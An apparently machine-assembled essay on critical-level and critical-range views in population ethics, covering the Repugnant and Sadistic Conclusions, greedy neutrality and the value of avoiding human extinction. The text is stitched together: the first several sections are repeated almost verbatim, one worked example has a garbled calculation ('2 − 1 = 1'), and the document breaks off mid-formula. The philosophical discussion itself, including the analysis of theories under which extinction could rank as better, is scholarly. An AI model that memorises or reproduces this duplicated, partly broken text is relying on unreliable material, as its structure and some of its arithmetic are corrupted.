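# Critical-level and critical-range views in population ethics and the value of the future

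## What do critical-level views say, and why would anyone hold one?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. A government that funds prenatal care or designs an aid package for a poor country changes who will live and how many, so it needs a way to rank populations of different sizes. Philosophers call a theory that ranks populations by their goodness a population axiology.

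Critical-level views are one family of theories in population ethics. On these views, an added life makes the world better only if its value for the person who lives it is above a fixed positive threshold, called the critical level. A later variant replaces the single threshold with a range of levels. The choice between theories matters most when the number of people involved is largest, for instance in judging how bad human extinction would be.

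### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

All the theories discussed here start from a person's welfare level, a number for how good their whole life is for them. Thornley explains in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that using these numbers requires assuming that one difference in welfare can be, say, twice the size of another, and that different people's welfare levels can be compared.

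A welfare scale needs a zero level, which is the welfare level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, the three economists who did most to develop critical-level views, set it at a life as good as one in which the person has no experiences. They insist that someone who never exists has no welfare level at all, rather than a level of zero, and they hold that nobody gains or loses by coming into existence.

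The simplest axiology is the total view, on which one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion. A little over a trillion people at level 1 have more, so on the total view their world is better, although each of their lives is barely above zero. More generally, the total view implies that for any population of wonderful lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows Parfit's picture of a life barely worth living, with assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak. Some philosophers accept the conclusion and keep the total view, while critical-level views offer an alternative for those who can't accept it.

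### The formula

The change to the total view is small. Subtract the critical level, c, from each person's welfare level, w, before adding up:

V = sum of (w − c)

The difference w − c is a life's contributive value, the amount it adds to the value of the population. If c is zero, the formula is the same as the total view's.

Thornley compares a population of one person at level 5, written {5}, with a population of three people at level 2, written {2, 2, 2}. With c = 0, they score 5 and 6, so the three-person population is better. With c = 4, they score 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 × (2 − 4) = −6, so the one-person population is better. The ranking switches at c = 0.5, where both populations score 4.5.

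The critical level matters only when comparing populations of different sizes, because c is subtracted the same number of times from populations of the same size. In different-size comparisons, it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = 4, a life at level 1 contributes −3, so a trillion such lives contribute −3 trillion, and adding more makes the total worse.

A positive critical level counts against starting some lives below the threshold, but it gives no reason to end them. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) show this with a worked case in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*. Suppose the critical level c is 2 and two people live, one at level 4 and one at level 1. The score is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Killing the second person does not remove them from the sum, since they have still lived. It only lowers their lifetime welfare, say from 1 to 0, and the score falls to 2 − 2 =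 0. If the second person had never been created, the score would be 2, which is better than 1.

### The case for a positive critical level

Blackorby and colleagues credit the idea of a fixed critical level to Parfit. The formal theory begins with Blackorby and Donaldson's *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). They applied social-choice theory to population size, stating conditions that a ranking should meet and then proving which rankings meet them. Their conditions led to a class of views they named "critical-level generalized utilitarianism". The "generalized" part, which nothing below depends on, lets the theory transform welfare levels before summing them, so that gains to badly-off people can count for more.

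Bossert joined Blackorby and Donaldson for a 1995 article that extended critical-level utilitarianism across time. The three then presented the theory in *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (1997), published in *Economics and Philosophy*. In *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (1997), they recommended a critical level above zero to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

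That reason rests on an argument as well as on distaste. Suppose adding a person above the zero level always improves the world, a principle economists call Pareto plus. If we start with ten people at level 100, then adding 990 people at level 1 is an improvement. The thousand people now have an average of 1.99. Sharing welfare equally and raising everyone slightly, to level 2, looks like another improvement. If it is, a thousand people at level 2 is a better outcome than ten people at level 100. The same steps work from any starting point and down to any level above zero. Blackorby and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that anyone who favours equality even weakly must give up Pareto plus or accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

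Critical-level views give up Pareto plus, the principle that adding a person with a life worth living makes an outcome better if no one else is affected. Critics of the principle write that it "appears to rest on the idea" that people who do not exist have interests. I doubt this objection is as strong as they think.

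## What do critical-level views say, and why would anyone hold one?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. A government that funds prenatal care or designs an aid package for a poor country affects who will exist and how many people there will be, so it needs a way to rank populations of different sizes. A population axiology is a theory that ranks populations by how good they are.

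On critical-level views in population ethics, adding a life makes the world better only if the life's value for the person living it exceeds a fixed positive threshold, called the critical level. A later variant replaces the single threshold with a range of levels. The choice between theories of population ethics matters most when the number of lives involved is largest, for instance in judging how bad human extinction would be.

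### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

All the theories discussed here start from a welfare level, a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. As Thornley explains in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, using these numbers means assuming that one difference in welfare can be, say, twice the size of another, and that different people's welfare levels can be compared.

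The zero level is the welfare level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) set it at a life as good as one in which the person has no experiences. These three economists did much of the work of developing critical-level views. They insist that someone who never exists has no welfare level, not even zero, and on their account nobody gains by coming into existence.

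The simplest axiology is the total view, on which one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion. A little over a trillion people at level 1 have more, so on the total view their world is better, although each life is barely above zero. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of wonderful lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows Parfit's picture of what such a life might contain: assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak. Some philosophers accept the conclusion and keep the total view. Critical-level views offer an alternative to people who find the conclusion unacceptable.

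### The formula

The change to the total view is small. Subtract the critical level, c, from each person's welfare level, w, before adding up:

V = sum of (w − c)

A life adds w − c to the value of the population, and this amount is called its contributive value. If c is zero, the formula reduces to the total view.

In an example from Thornley, one population is a single person at level 5, written {5}, and the other is three people at level 2, written {2, 2, 2}. With c = 0 they score 5 and 6, so the three-person population is better. With c = 4 the single person scores 5 − 4 = 1, while the three people contribute 2 − 4 = −2 each, for a total of −6, so the one-person population is better. The ranking changes at c = 0.5, where both populations score 4.5.

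The critical level c makes no difference when comparing populations of the same size, because it is subtracted the same number of times from each total. It matters only when the sizes differ, and in those cases it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. If c = 4, a life at level 1 contributes −3, so a trillion such lives contribute −3 trillion, and adding more lowers the total further.

A positive critical level counts against creating people whose lifetime welfare would be below it, but that is not a reason to end their lives once they exist. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) show this with an example in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*. Let c = 2, and let two people live, one at level 4 and one at level 1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1. Killing the second person would not remove them from the sum, since they have still lived. It would only lower their lifetime welfare, say from 1 to 0,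 and the score would fall to 2 − 2 = 0. If the second person had never been created, the score would be 2, from the first person alone.

### The case for a positive critical level

Blackorby and colleagues credit the idea of a fixed critical level to Parfit. The formal theory begins with Blackorby and Donaldson's *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). They applied the method of social-choice theory to population size, stating conditions that a ranking should meet and then proving which rankings meet them. Their conditions led to a class of views they named "critical-level generalized utilitarianism". The "generalized" part, which the discussion below doesn't depend on, lets the theory transform welfare levels before summing them, so that gains to badly-off people can count for more.

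Bossert joined Blackorby and Donaldson for a 1995 article that extended the theory to cover different time periods. The three then presented it in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* in *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (1997). Their *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (1997) explicitly recommends a critical level above zero to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

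That reason is supported by an argument as well as by distaste. If adding a person above the zero level always improves the world, a principle known as Pareto plus, then adding 990 people at level 1 to ten people at level 100 is an improvement. The thousand people now have an average of 1.99. Sharing welfare equally and raising everyone very slightly, to level 2, looks like another improvement. The resulting population of a thousand people at level 2 is then better than the original ten at level 100. The same steps work from any starting point and down to any level above zero. Blackorby and colleagues prove in general that a theory that never counts equality as a loss must either drop Pareto plus or accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

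Critical-level theorists reject Pareto plus, the principle that adding a good life makes the world better. They argue that it seems to assume that people who do not exist have interests, which is hard to defend. This objection is weaker than they suggest, because a believer in the total view can hold that a good life makes the world better without holding that creating someone benefits that person. Critical-level theorists need the same distinction for lives above the critical level, c. Their real motivation is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

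Their other main argument concerns people the choice doesn't affect. In Blackorby and colleagues' example, a parent has a disabled child and can spend resources in one of two ways. If the parent spends them on that child, the parent ends up at level 6 and the child at 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends them on that one, the parent is at 6, the first child at 0 and the second at 6. Euclid is long dead, and his life is the same either way. Yet on the average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, the better choice depends on how well Euclid lived, which is hard to believe. If Euclid's level was 4, the averages are 5 and 4, so helping the existing child is better. If it was −10, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better.

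Existence independence, a form of separability, rules this out. Under this condition, the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on the welfare, or even the existence, of people who are equally well off in both. Blackorby and colleagues also imagine a space colony that has lost contact with Earth. The colonists should be able to rank their own options without knowing how many people live on Earth or how well off they are. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) had earlier used a related condition, "independence of the utilities of the dead", in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*. They derived the critical-level family from it in a model where birth dates and lengths of life vary. The derivation also rules out discounting the welfare of later generations.

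Existence independence also explains why the critical level has to be constant. Suppose adding a life at level 4 to some population leaves it exactly as good as before. The addition doesn't affect anyone else, so existence independence lets us replace them with any other unaffected people. Adding a life at level 4 must therefore be neutral in every population. Blackorby and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a ranking ignores who has which welfare level, counts a gain for some and a loss for none as an improvement, has no sudden jumps, satisfies existence independence, and has a critical level for at least one population. If it also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, it must be a critical-level view with a positive c.

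The total view passes every test in that list except the last. In the parent's choice, it gives 11 against 12, while a critical level of c = 2 gives 7 against 6, and neither result depends on what Euclid's life was like. Separability is therefore a good reason to prefer critical-level views to the average view, but not to the total view. Readers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion may prefer to keep the total view, which sets c = 0.

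A third consideration, which does bear on whether c should be 0 or higher, is that many people think it better to prolong one good life than to replace it with another. On the total view, one life at level 10 and two lives at level 5 are equally good. With c = 4, the single long life scores 6 and the two short ones together score 2. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Arrhenius (2008) finds this argument in John Broome's *Weighing Lives* and thinks it fails. His reasons seem largely right.

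For one thing, the length of a life doesn't affect the result. The formula ranks an outcome higher when the same total welfare is divided among fewer people, even if that total is negative. With c = 4, one life at −10 scores −14 and two lives at −5 score −18, so the outcome where one person bears all the suffering ranks higher. Arrhenius also suspects that the intuition is about not making an existing person worse off. Suppose a couple can either extend their child's life and have a second child with a short one, or leave the first child's life short and have a second child with a long one. The welfare levels are the same either way, so the critical-level formula yields a tie. Arrhenius expects that most people would extend the existing child's life.

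### The Sadistic Conclusion

The best-known objection to critical-level views comes from Arrhenius. Suppose the critical level is 4 and we must add some people to the world, leaving everyone else unaffected. We can add one person with an awful life, at level −10, which contributes −10 − 4 = −14. Or we can add fifteen people at level 3, all with lives worth living. Each contributes 3 − 4 = −1, so together they contribute −15. The view therefore implies that it is better to add the one awful life.

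A critical-level view with a positive critical level c implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding some number of good lives can be worse than adding some number of awful ones. A life at a level between zero and c is good for the person who lives it but has negative contributive value, so adding enough such lives is worse than adding any fixed number of awful lives, however bad they are. If c is 4, for example, a million people at −100 contribute −104 million, while 105 million people at level 3 contribute −105 million.

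Arrhenius has another case that gets less attention but is arguably just as bad for critical-level views, since nobody in it has a life below zero. One population is a single person at level 1, and the other is ten people all at level 3. The second has more total and average welfare and is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than the person in the first. With c = 4, the first scores −3 and the second −10, so the view ranks the first as better.

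### Where to put the threshold

A natural response is to look for a critical level c that makes the problem tolerable. The table gives the contributive value of four lives under four critical levels.

| Welfare level of the added life | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 4 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −10.5 | −14 | −60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −3 | −49 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | −45 |
| 40 | 40 | 39.5 | 36 | −10 |

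If c = 0.5, the only good lives that count as a loss are those below level 0.5. A life at level 1 still has positive value, so enough of them will outweigh any given population of better lives. Ten billion people at level 100 now score 995 billion, and it takes about two trillion people at level 1 to beat them, compared with just over one trillion on the total view. The theory technically avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since lives below 0.5 can never add up to anything good, but the conclusion it permits instead is hardly more attractive.

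At c = 50 that problem disappears, because only populations of very good lives can overtake the ten billion. But a life at level 40 then counts as a loss of 10, and seven such lives are worse than one life at −10. The argument from long lives also supports a high critical level. Arrhenius considers parents whose existing child will have eighty very good years if they have no other, and forty-one if they have a second child, who would then get eighty. If a very good year counts as one unit, having the second child makes things better unless c is at least 41. A critical-level view can therefore deny that the second child's life outweighs the first child's loss only if it also implies that adding a life of forty very good years makes the world worse.

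Thornley shows that changing c cannot fix this. Two lives on either side of the critical level can differ by only one sweet's worth of pleasure and one hangnail's worth of pain. Yet enough of the slightly better lives are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse lives are worse than any population of awful ones. The first claim is hard to believe if c is low, and the second is hard to believe if c is high. If c is in between, both are moderately hard to believe.

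### The defenders' reply

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson acknowledge that their view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. They argue that it is worth accepting and give two reasons for thinking it less bad than it sounds.

Their first point is that the conclusion depends on numbers. On any critical-level view, a population of good lives below the critical level is better than an awful population of the same size. The good lives become worse only when we multiply them, and the theory already implies that multiplying them is undesirable. This correctly explains where the conclusion comes from, but it does little as a defence for someone who finds it incredible that adding good lives should make things worse without limit, because that is the premise in dispute.

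The other point is that someone who uses the theory picks the best available option, and if any available option has average welfare above c, the best one does too. In that case, the comparison between an awful population and a mediocre one doesn't affect the choice. They conclude that we need not worry about the Sadistic Conclusion if average welfare stays above the critical level.

That works for the conclusion as they define it, which compares whole populations on their own, but not for Arrhenius's version, which concerns adding people to an existing population. Take a world of a hundred people at level 50, with c = 4, so that it scores 4,600. Suppose we must add either the one life at −10 or the fifteen lives at 3. Adding the one life brings the score to 4,586, and adding the fifteen brings it to 4,585. Average welfare is above 40 either way, and the theory still ranks adding the awful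 life higher. Adding no one would be better than either, but that is not always possible.

Blackorby and colleagues also built a "restricted" critical-level view that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion as they define it. It uses the ordinary formula when average welfare is above c, ranks by average welfare when the average is between zero and c, and in effect ranks by total welfare when the average is zero or lower. This view gives up separability, so in the parent's choice, with c = 2, it favours helping the existing child if Euclid's level was 10 but having the second child if it was −14. It also doesn't help with the hundred people at level 50, since the average there is above c and the ordinary formula applies. Blackorby and colleagues say that if forced to choose they would keep the unrestricted view, because separability matters more to them than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. They held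 to this in *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), where they found "significant defects" in the principles that avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and a strong form of the Sadistic one. Bossert has since written a solo paper on the subject, which Thornley cites as a defence of a positive critical level.

The reply makes the objection easier to accept but doesn't remove it. How much easier depends on what one thinks of the alternatives. The defenders have a fair point here, and Arrhenius's impossibility theorem in a way supports it. The theorem starts from three modest conditions. First, if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better. Second, if adding some people below the existing level is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad. Third, a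 single slightly bad life must not outweigh a large enough number of excellent ones. Any theory that ranks all populations and meets these conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or a preference in some cases for an unequal population over an equal one of the same size with more welfare. Critical-level theorists knowingly accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

The theorem assumes that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Arrhenius considers dropping that assumption but doubts that this will give a satisfactory way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. More recently, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga have studied principles that leave some pairs of populations unranked, in *Population ethics with thresholds*.

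## What changes if the threshold is a range rather than a point?

A single critical level fits badly with a common intuition about having children. If a couple have a child who will live a decent life and affect nobody else, many people don't think the world has become better or worse. John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. Broome (2005) shares it, and quotes Jan Narveson's remark that we are in favour of making people happy "but neutral about making happy people". The intuition has limits, since adding a miserable life makes the world worse and adding a wonderful one may make it better, but it covers a wide range of lives in between. With c = 4, only a life at exactly 4 is neutral, and adding a life at 3.9 makes the world worse.

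### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

If "neutral" has its obvious meaning, that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without, then adding a person can be neutral at one level of wellbeing at most. Rabinowicz (2009) explains why in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*. Suppose adding Cain to a world containing Adam and Eve leaves it exactly as good as before, whether his life is at level 1 or level 3. Then the two worlds with Cain must be equally good. But they contain the same three people, Adam and Eve fare the same in both, and Cain is better off in the second, so the second must be better, which is a contradiction.

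Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) argue in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* that if there is even one level of wellbeing at which adding a person leaves the world equally good, then adding a person above that level makes the world better and adding one below it makes the world worse. That leaves no room for a neutral band. Anyone who believes in such a band therefore has to say that adding a person within it makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, which means that the outcomes with and without that person are incommensurable.

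### The critical-range rule

The 1996 paper was partly a response to Broome, who had argued that any single critical level is either too low or too high. Following a suggestion of Parfit's, Blackorby and colleagues replaced the single level with a range. Each population gets a score from the critical-level formula for every level q in the range. Population X is at least as good as population Y only if X scores at least as high as Y at every q. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incommensurable.

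The earlier populations {5} and {2, 2, 2} are incommensurable if the range runs from 0 to 4, because the larger population scores higher at q = 0 and the smaller one scores higher at q = 4. If the range ran from 1 to 4, {5} would be better, because the ranking switches at q = 0.5, which is outside that range. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the gap between the two scores changes at a steady rate as q rises.

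Adding a life at welfare level w changes the score by w − q, where q is the critical level. A life at 6 raises the score for every q in the range, and a life at −1 lowers it for every q. A life at 2 raises the score for some values of q and lowers it for others, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. This matches the intuition of neutrality, including its limits on which lives count as neutral.

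The range also softens both of the standard objections to critical-level views. A large enough population at level 1 scores higher than ten billion people at level 100 when q = 0 but never when q = 4, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. In the Sadistic Conclusion example, the one life at −10 still scores higher than the fifteen lives at 3 when q = 4, but at q = 0 the fifteen lives score 45 and the one life scores −10. Adding the awful life is therefore no longer better. But adding the fifteen good lives isn't better either, and Rabinowicz concedes that this kind of result may seem implausible. Even this improvement depends on the range reaching down to zero. If it ran from 2 to 4, adding good lives at level 1 would be a loss at every q, and the Sadistic Conclusion would follow again.

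A disadvantage of using a range is that the rule settles fewer choices. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, we have 24 units of income to share equally among however many people we create, and a person with income I has a welfare level of 1 − 1/I. On the total view, it is best to create twelve people. With a critical range from 1/4 to 3/4, every population size from three to nine is permissible, meaning that no other size is better.

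A range can also allow a series of reasonable choices to lead to a worse outcome. Suppose x is better than z, while y is incommensurable with both. Someone can reasonably turn down x for a later choice between y and z, then reasonably pick z, which is worse than x. They could avoid this by picking a single critical level from the range and sticking to it, but then they would be acting like a critical-level theorist.

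### Incommensurable, on a par, or vague?

The term "incommensurable" specifies only which relations don't hold between two populations. Blackorby and colleagues add nothing further and describe such populations as "not ranked". Philosophers have wanted to say more, and much of the debate is about Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004).

Broome finds the intuition of neutrality attractive but rejects it. In Rabinowicz's account of Broome's theory, there is exactly one neutral level for existence, which works like the critical level c, but it is vague which level that is. If every level from 0 to 4 is an admissible candidate, it is indeterminate whether adding a life at 2 makes the world better. On the incommensurability reading, adding that life determinately does not make the world better.

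This explains why other authors classify Broome's theory differently. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, treats it as a critical-level view with a positive level whose location is vague. Thornley lists it among critical-range views and reads the range as one of indeterminacy. Bykvist's label fits the book better, because Broome argues there about where "the" neutral level lies. He puts that level above zero, arguing that a life spent wholly at the zero level may be as bad as one spent in a coma, and "very plausibly, it would be better if it never started". Using Thornley's label makes little difference, though, because the two readings settle the same comparisons, apart from ties at the ends of the range. Broome says that the choice between vagueness and incommensurability "does not make much difference in practice".

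Broome prefers vagueness partly because incommensurability looks to him like "a fudge" here. Standard examples of incommensurability involve a clash between different values, such as loyalty to one's country and love for one's family. But when we merely add a person, one option just contains more of whatever value people have.

Another argument starts from the edges of the range, which are presumably blurred. Suppose it is indeterminate whether adding a life at 4 makes the world better, while a life at 2 is definitely inside the range. Adding the life at 2 definitely doesn't make the world worse, so adding one at 4 definitely doesn't either. It is then indeterminate whether the world with the life at 4 is better than the world without it, but definitely false that the world without it is better. Broome argues that this is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether x is better than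 y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. If he is right, no level is definitely inside the range.

Rabinowicz retells a good counterexample to that principle from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally excellent except that one has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts towards being an excellent philosopher. The more eloquent one is definitely not worse, but it is indeterminate whether he is better or equally good. Adding a life near the top of the range seems to have the same structure, so the argument from blurred edges fails. Broome acknowledged the force of Carlson's criticism in a late footnote to *Weighing Lives*. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he later distinguished a soft from a hard kind of incommensurability and held that the soft kind is simply vagueness.

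Rabinowicz and Mozaffar Qizilbash answer the "fudge" complaint by reading the range as parity, Ruth Chang's term for a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equally good. They define parity differently. For Rabinowicz, one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two outcomes are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each critical level in the range gives one permissible ranking of populations. Someone who ranks by q = 0 prefers {2, 2, 2}, someone who ranks by q = 4 prefers {5}, and neither is making a mistake. Broome's theory permits only one ranking, which Rabinowicz finds "counter-intuitively dogmatic". Broome replied that opposite preferences may be fine in matters of taste but hardly in moral ones.

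Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* defends the view that parity is rough equality. If an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one are roughly equal, a slightly better French meal needn't be better than the Italian one, but a significantly better one would be. On this view, the neutral lives are the "merely satisfactory" ones, which fall between miserable and flourishing lives. Broome objected that this makes the range too narrow, since most people think a wide variety of lives are neutral additions. Qizilbash answers that "merely satisfactory" may cover a wide variety of lives, and also considers weaker versions of the view with a wider range.

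### Greedy neutrality

Broome's most serious objection concerns combining neutral additions with gains and losses. Thornley illustrates it with one person at level 20 and a range from 0 to 4. If we lower that person's welfare by 1 and add a new person at level 2, one change is bad and the other is supposed to be neutral, so the result ought to be worse. But the new population is incommensurable with the original, and it stays so however often we repeat the step.

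| Population | Score at q = 0 | Score at q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| one person at 20 | 20 | 16 |
| that person at 19, one new life at 2 | 21 | 13 |
| that person at 18, two new lives at 2 | 22 | 10 |
| that person at −30, fifty new lives at 2 | 70 | −134 |

In the last row the first person's life is awful, yet under the rule the outcome is still not worse than the original. Adding people can also neutralize gains. Raising the first person from 20 to 30 is an improvement, but if we also add six people at level 2, the result is incommensurable with the original. Broome calls this greedy neutrality, "capable of swallowing up badness and goodness and neutralizing it". Global warming will kill people and also change who gets born, and Broome finds it incredible that the new lives might stop global warming from being bad overall.

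Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" has two senses. It can describe an addition that makes no difference to the value of the world, in which case a loss combined with such an addition would still be a loss. Or it can describe an addition that, taken alone, makes the world neither better nor worse. The intuition of neutrality uses the second sense, which doesn't imply that we can ignore neutral additions when other things change too. Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory is just as greedy. On that theory it is indeterminate whether the last row of the table is worse than the first, which is hardly easier to believe. Broome accepts this, but says he never meant vagueness as an account of neutrality.

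Thornley says that Johann Frick and Johan Gustafsson also accept greediness. Gustafsson's version changes the range to cover only lives that are neither good, bad, nor strictly neutral for the person living them, so adding a life that is good for someone always makes the world better. This avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, though enough lives inside the range can still cancel any loss.

Rabinowicz is right that greedy neutrality isn't a contradiction. But the objection is persuasive largely because of the result in the last row of the table, which is just as hard to believe whatever we mean by "neutral". The result is especially awkward for anyone who accepts the critical-range rule and also thinks parity is rough equality. The two outcomes would remain incommensurable even if we raised the welfare of the person in the first row from 20 to 60, so they can't be roughly equal.

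Thornley strengthens the objection by considering blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad, such as a life of dreamless sleep. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 3, which includes blank lives at level 0. One world has ten wonderful lives at level 100, and another has ten awful lives at −100. At q = 3, they score 970 and −1,030. Each blank life added to the first world lowers its score by 3, so adding 667 of them lowers it to −1,031, below the second world's score. The first world is then no longer better than the second.

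Moving the range doesn't help. If it runs from 0 to 4, the same result follows with 667 lives at level 1, and we can suppose those lives contain some happiness and no suffering. Everything in the first world is then good or neutral and everything in the second is bad, yet the first still isn't better. Narrowing the range only increases the number of lives needed. With a range from 0 to 0.1, it takes 40,001 lives at level 0.05.

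This is a serious drawback, and it doesn't seem to me to depend on any dispute about words. However, a critical-level view with c = 4 does worse in the same case, since it ranks the happy world below the awful one. If the threshold is instead a range that includes 4, the two worlds are incommensurable.

Thornley also objects that the critical-range rule ranks every pair of populations of the same size, because q cancels out. Yet a turbulent life of great highs and lows may be neither better nor worse than a drab life of Muzak and potatoes, and a slight improvement to the drab life, such as adding ketchup, need not make it better than the turbulent one. If so, some incommensurability arises within lives, and a range of critical levels can't explain it.

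### The shape of the range

The rule assumes that the neutral levels form an unbroken band. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, adapt a result from the 1996 paper to show that this follows from only transitivity and the principle that raising someone's welfare never makes a same-size population worse. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 1 or 3 gives a world incommensurable with the original, but that adding them at level 2 gives a world we can rank against it. If the world with the person at 2 is at least as good as the original, so is the world with the person at 3, since that person is better off and nobody is worse off. If the original is at least as good as the world with the person at 2, it is also at least as good as the world with the person at 1. Both cases contradict the assumption that levels 1 and 3 give incommensurable worlds, so there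 can be no gap at 2. If we also assume that some lives are good enough to improve the world and others bad enough to worsen it, the band must have an upper and a lower limit.

They also distinguish two rules that several authors had treated as equivalent, but which agree only when the range excludes its endpoints. When the range is 0 to 4, adding a life at exactly 4 makes the world better under the rule given above, which they call critical-band utilitarianism, because the larger population scores the same at level 4 and higher at every level below it. If we instead require a strictly higher score at every level, the two worlds are incommensurable.

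Bossert and colleagues make a more substantial change in *Population ethics with thresholds*, returning to a single critical level and adding a margin. One population is at least as good as another of a different size if its critical-level score is ahead by at least the margin, which can depend on the difference in size. If the margin grows in proportion to that difference, the result is the critical-range rule again. For example, a range from 0 to 4 is equivalent to a critical level of 2 with a margin of 2 for each extra person. At c = 2, {5} scores 3 and {2, 2, 2} scores 0. The sizes differ by two, so the margin is 4, and {5}'s lead of 3 is too small for it to count as at least as good as {2, 2, 2}.

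The new proposal keeps the margin constant, whatever the difference in population size. If the margin is 2, {5} is better than {2, 2, 2}. The neutral range for adding one person still runs from 0 to 4, but for adding ten people with equal welfare it shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.2.

This greatly limits greedy neutrality. In Thornley's case, the added lives at level 2 contribute nothing, and each step lowers the first person's welfare by 1. After one step the original population is ahead by 1, which is within the margin. After two steps it is ahead by 2, and from then on it is better.

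But with large numbers a constant margin hardly matters, and the theory behaves like an ordinary critical-level view with c = 2. Adding one life at −10 contributes −12 and adding fifteen lives at level 1 contributes −15, so adding the awful life counts as better and the Sadistic Conclusion returns. Setting the critical level at zero would avoid this but bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

A constant margin also conflicts with an axiom that Blackorby and colleagues used in 1996, under which a series of neutral additions leaves the final population incommensurable with the first. If c = 2 and the margin is 2, adding one person at level 3 is neutral, and so is adding a second, but adding both is an improvement. This result may appeal to someone who wants many small goods to add up, but probably not to someone drawn to the intuition of neutrality.

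## Is human extinction a catastrophe on these views?

A disaster that wiped out humanity would kill everyone alive and prevent every later birth. The deaths are bad on all the views discussed here, because they lower the lifetime welfare of people who exist whether or not the disaster happens. The views differ on how to value the lives that would have come afterwards.

Those later lives could easily matter more than the deaths. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) compares the tens of millions of people whom climate change is likely to kill with the billions who would die in an extreme climate catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance, the expected number of deaths from it is also in the tens of millions, so those deaths alone don't make it the main concern. But extinction in the next few thousand years would also prevent tens of trillions of lives, on what Broome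 calls a very conservative estimate. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early. Survival differs from extinction in that other people will outlive them.

### The value of later lives

Suppose that N people will live in the future if humanity survives, with average welfare w. A critical-level view subtracts the critical level c from each person's welfare, so the future adds N(w − c) to the value of the world. Let N be 10^16 and w be 10.

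| Critical level | Value of the future lives |
|---|---|
| c = 0 | 10^17 |
| c = 4 | 6 × 10^16 |
| c = 12 | −2 × 10^16 |

With c = 4, the future is worth 40 per cent less than on the total view, but losing it would still be enormously bad. With c = 12, each future life of average welfare has negative value, so preventing those lives is a gain. A larger N increases the size of the loss or gain but doesn't turn one into the other.

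The deaths make little difference to this result. If each of the 8 billion people alive loses 30 units of welfare, the total loss is 2.4 × 10^11, about one 83,000th of the gain at c = 12. On a critical-level view with c = 12, a world where everyone is killed tomorrow is therefore better than one where humanity survives. Blackorby and colleagues showed that killing someone whose welfare is below the critical level makes the world worse, but in their example the death doesn't prevent any births. A death that does prevent births may not make the world worse. On this view, a world where everyone lived out their lives and had no children would be better still, as long as this didn't lower their welfare.

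If the critical range runs from 0 to 4, extinction is a loss because the future lives have positive value at every level in the range. If it runs from 0 to 12, their total value is 10^17 at a critical level of 0 and −2 × 10^16 at a critical level of 12, so survival and extinction are incommensurable. For a very large future, extinction is clearly worse only if the average future life is at or above the top of the range. Whether lives are likely to be that good is partly an empirical question, to which MacAskill's evidence on how good lives are is relevant.

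### Greedy neutrality and eight billion deaths

Suppose instead that future lives will be at level 2 and the range is from 0 to 4. The absence of one such life is neutral, but because neutrality is greedy, the absence of enough of them can cancel the badness of the deaths. At a critical level q, survival beats extinction by

2.4 × 10^11 + N(2 − q)

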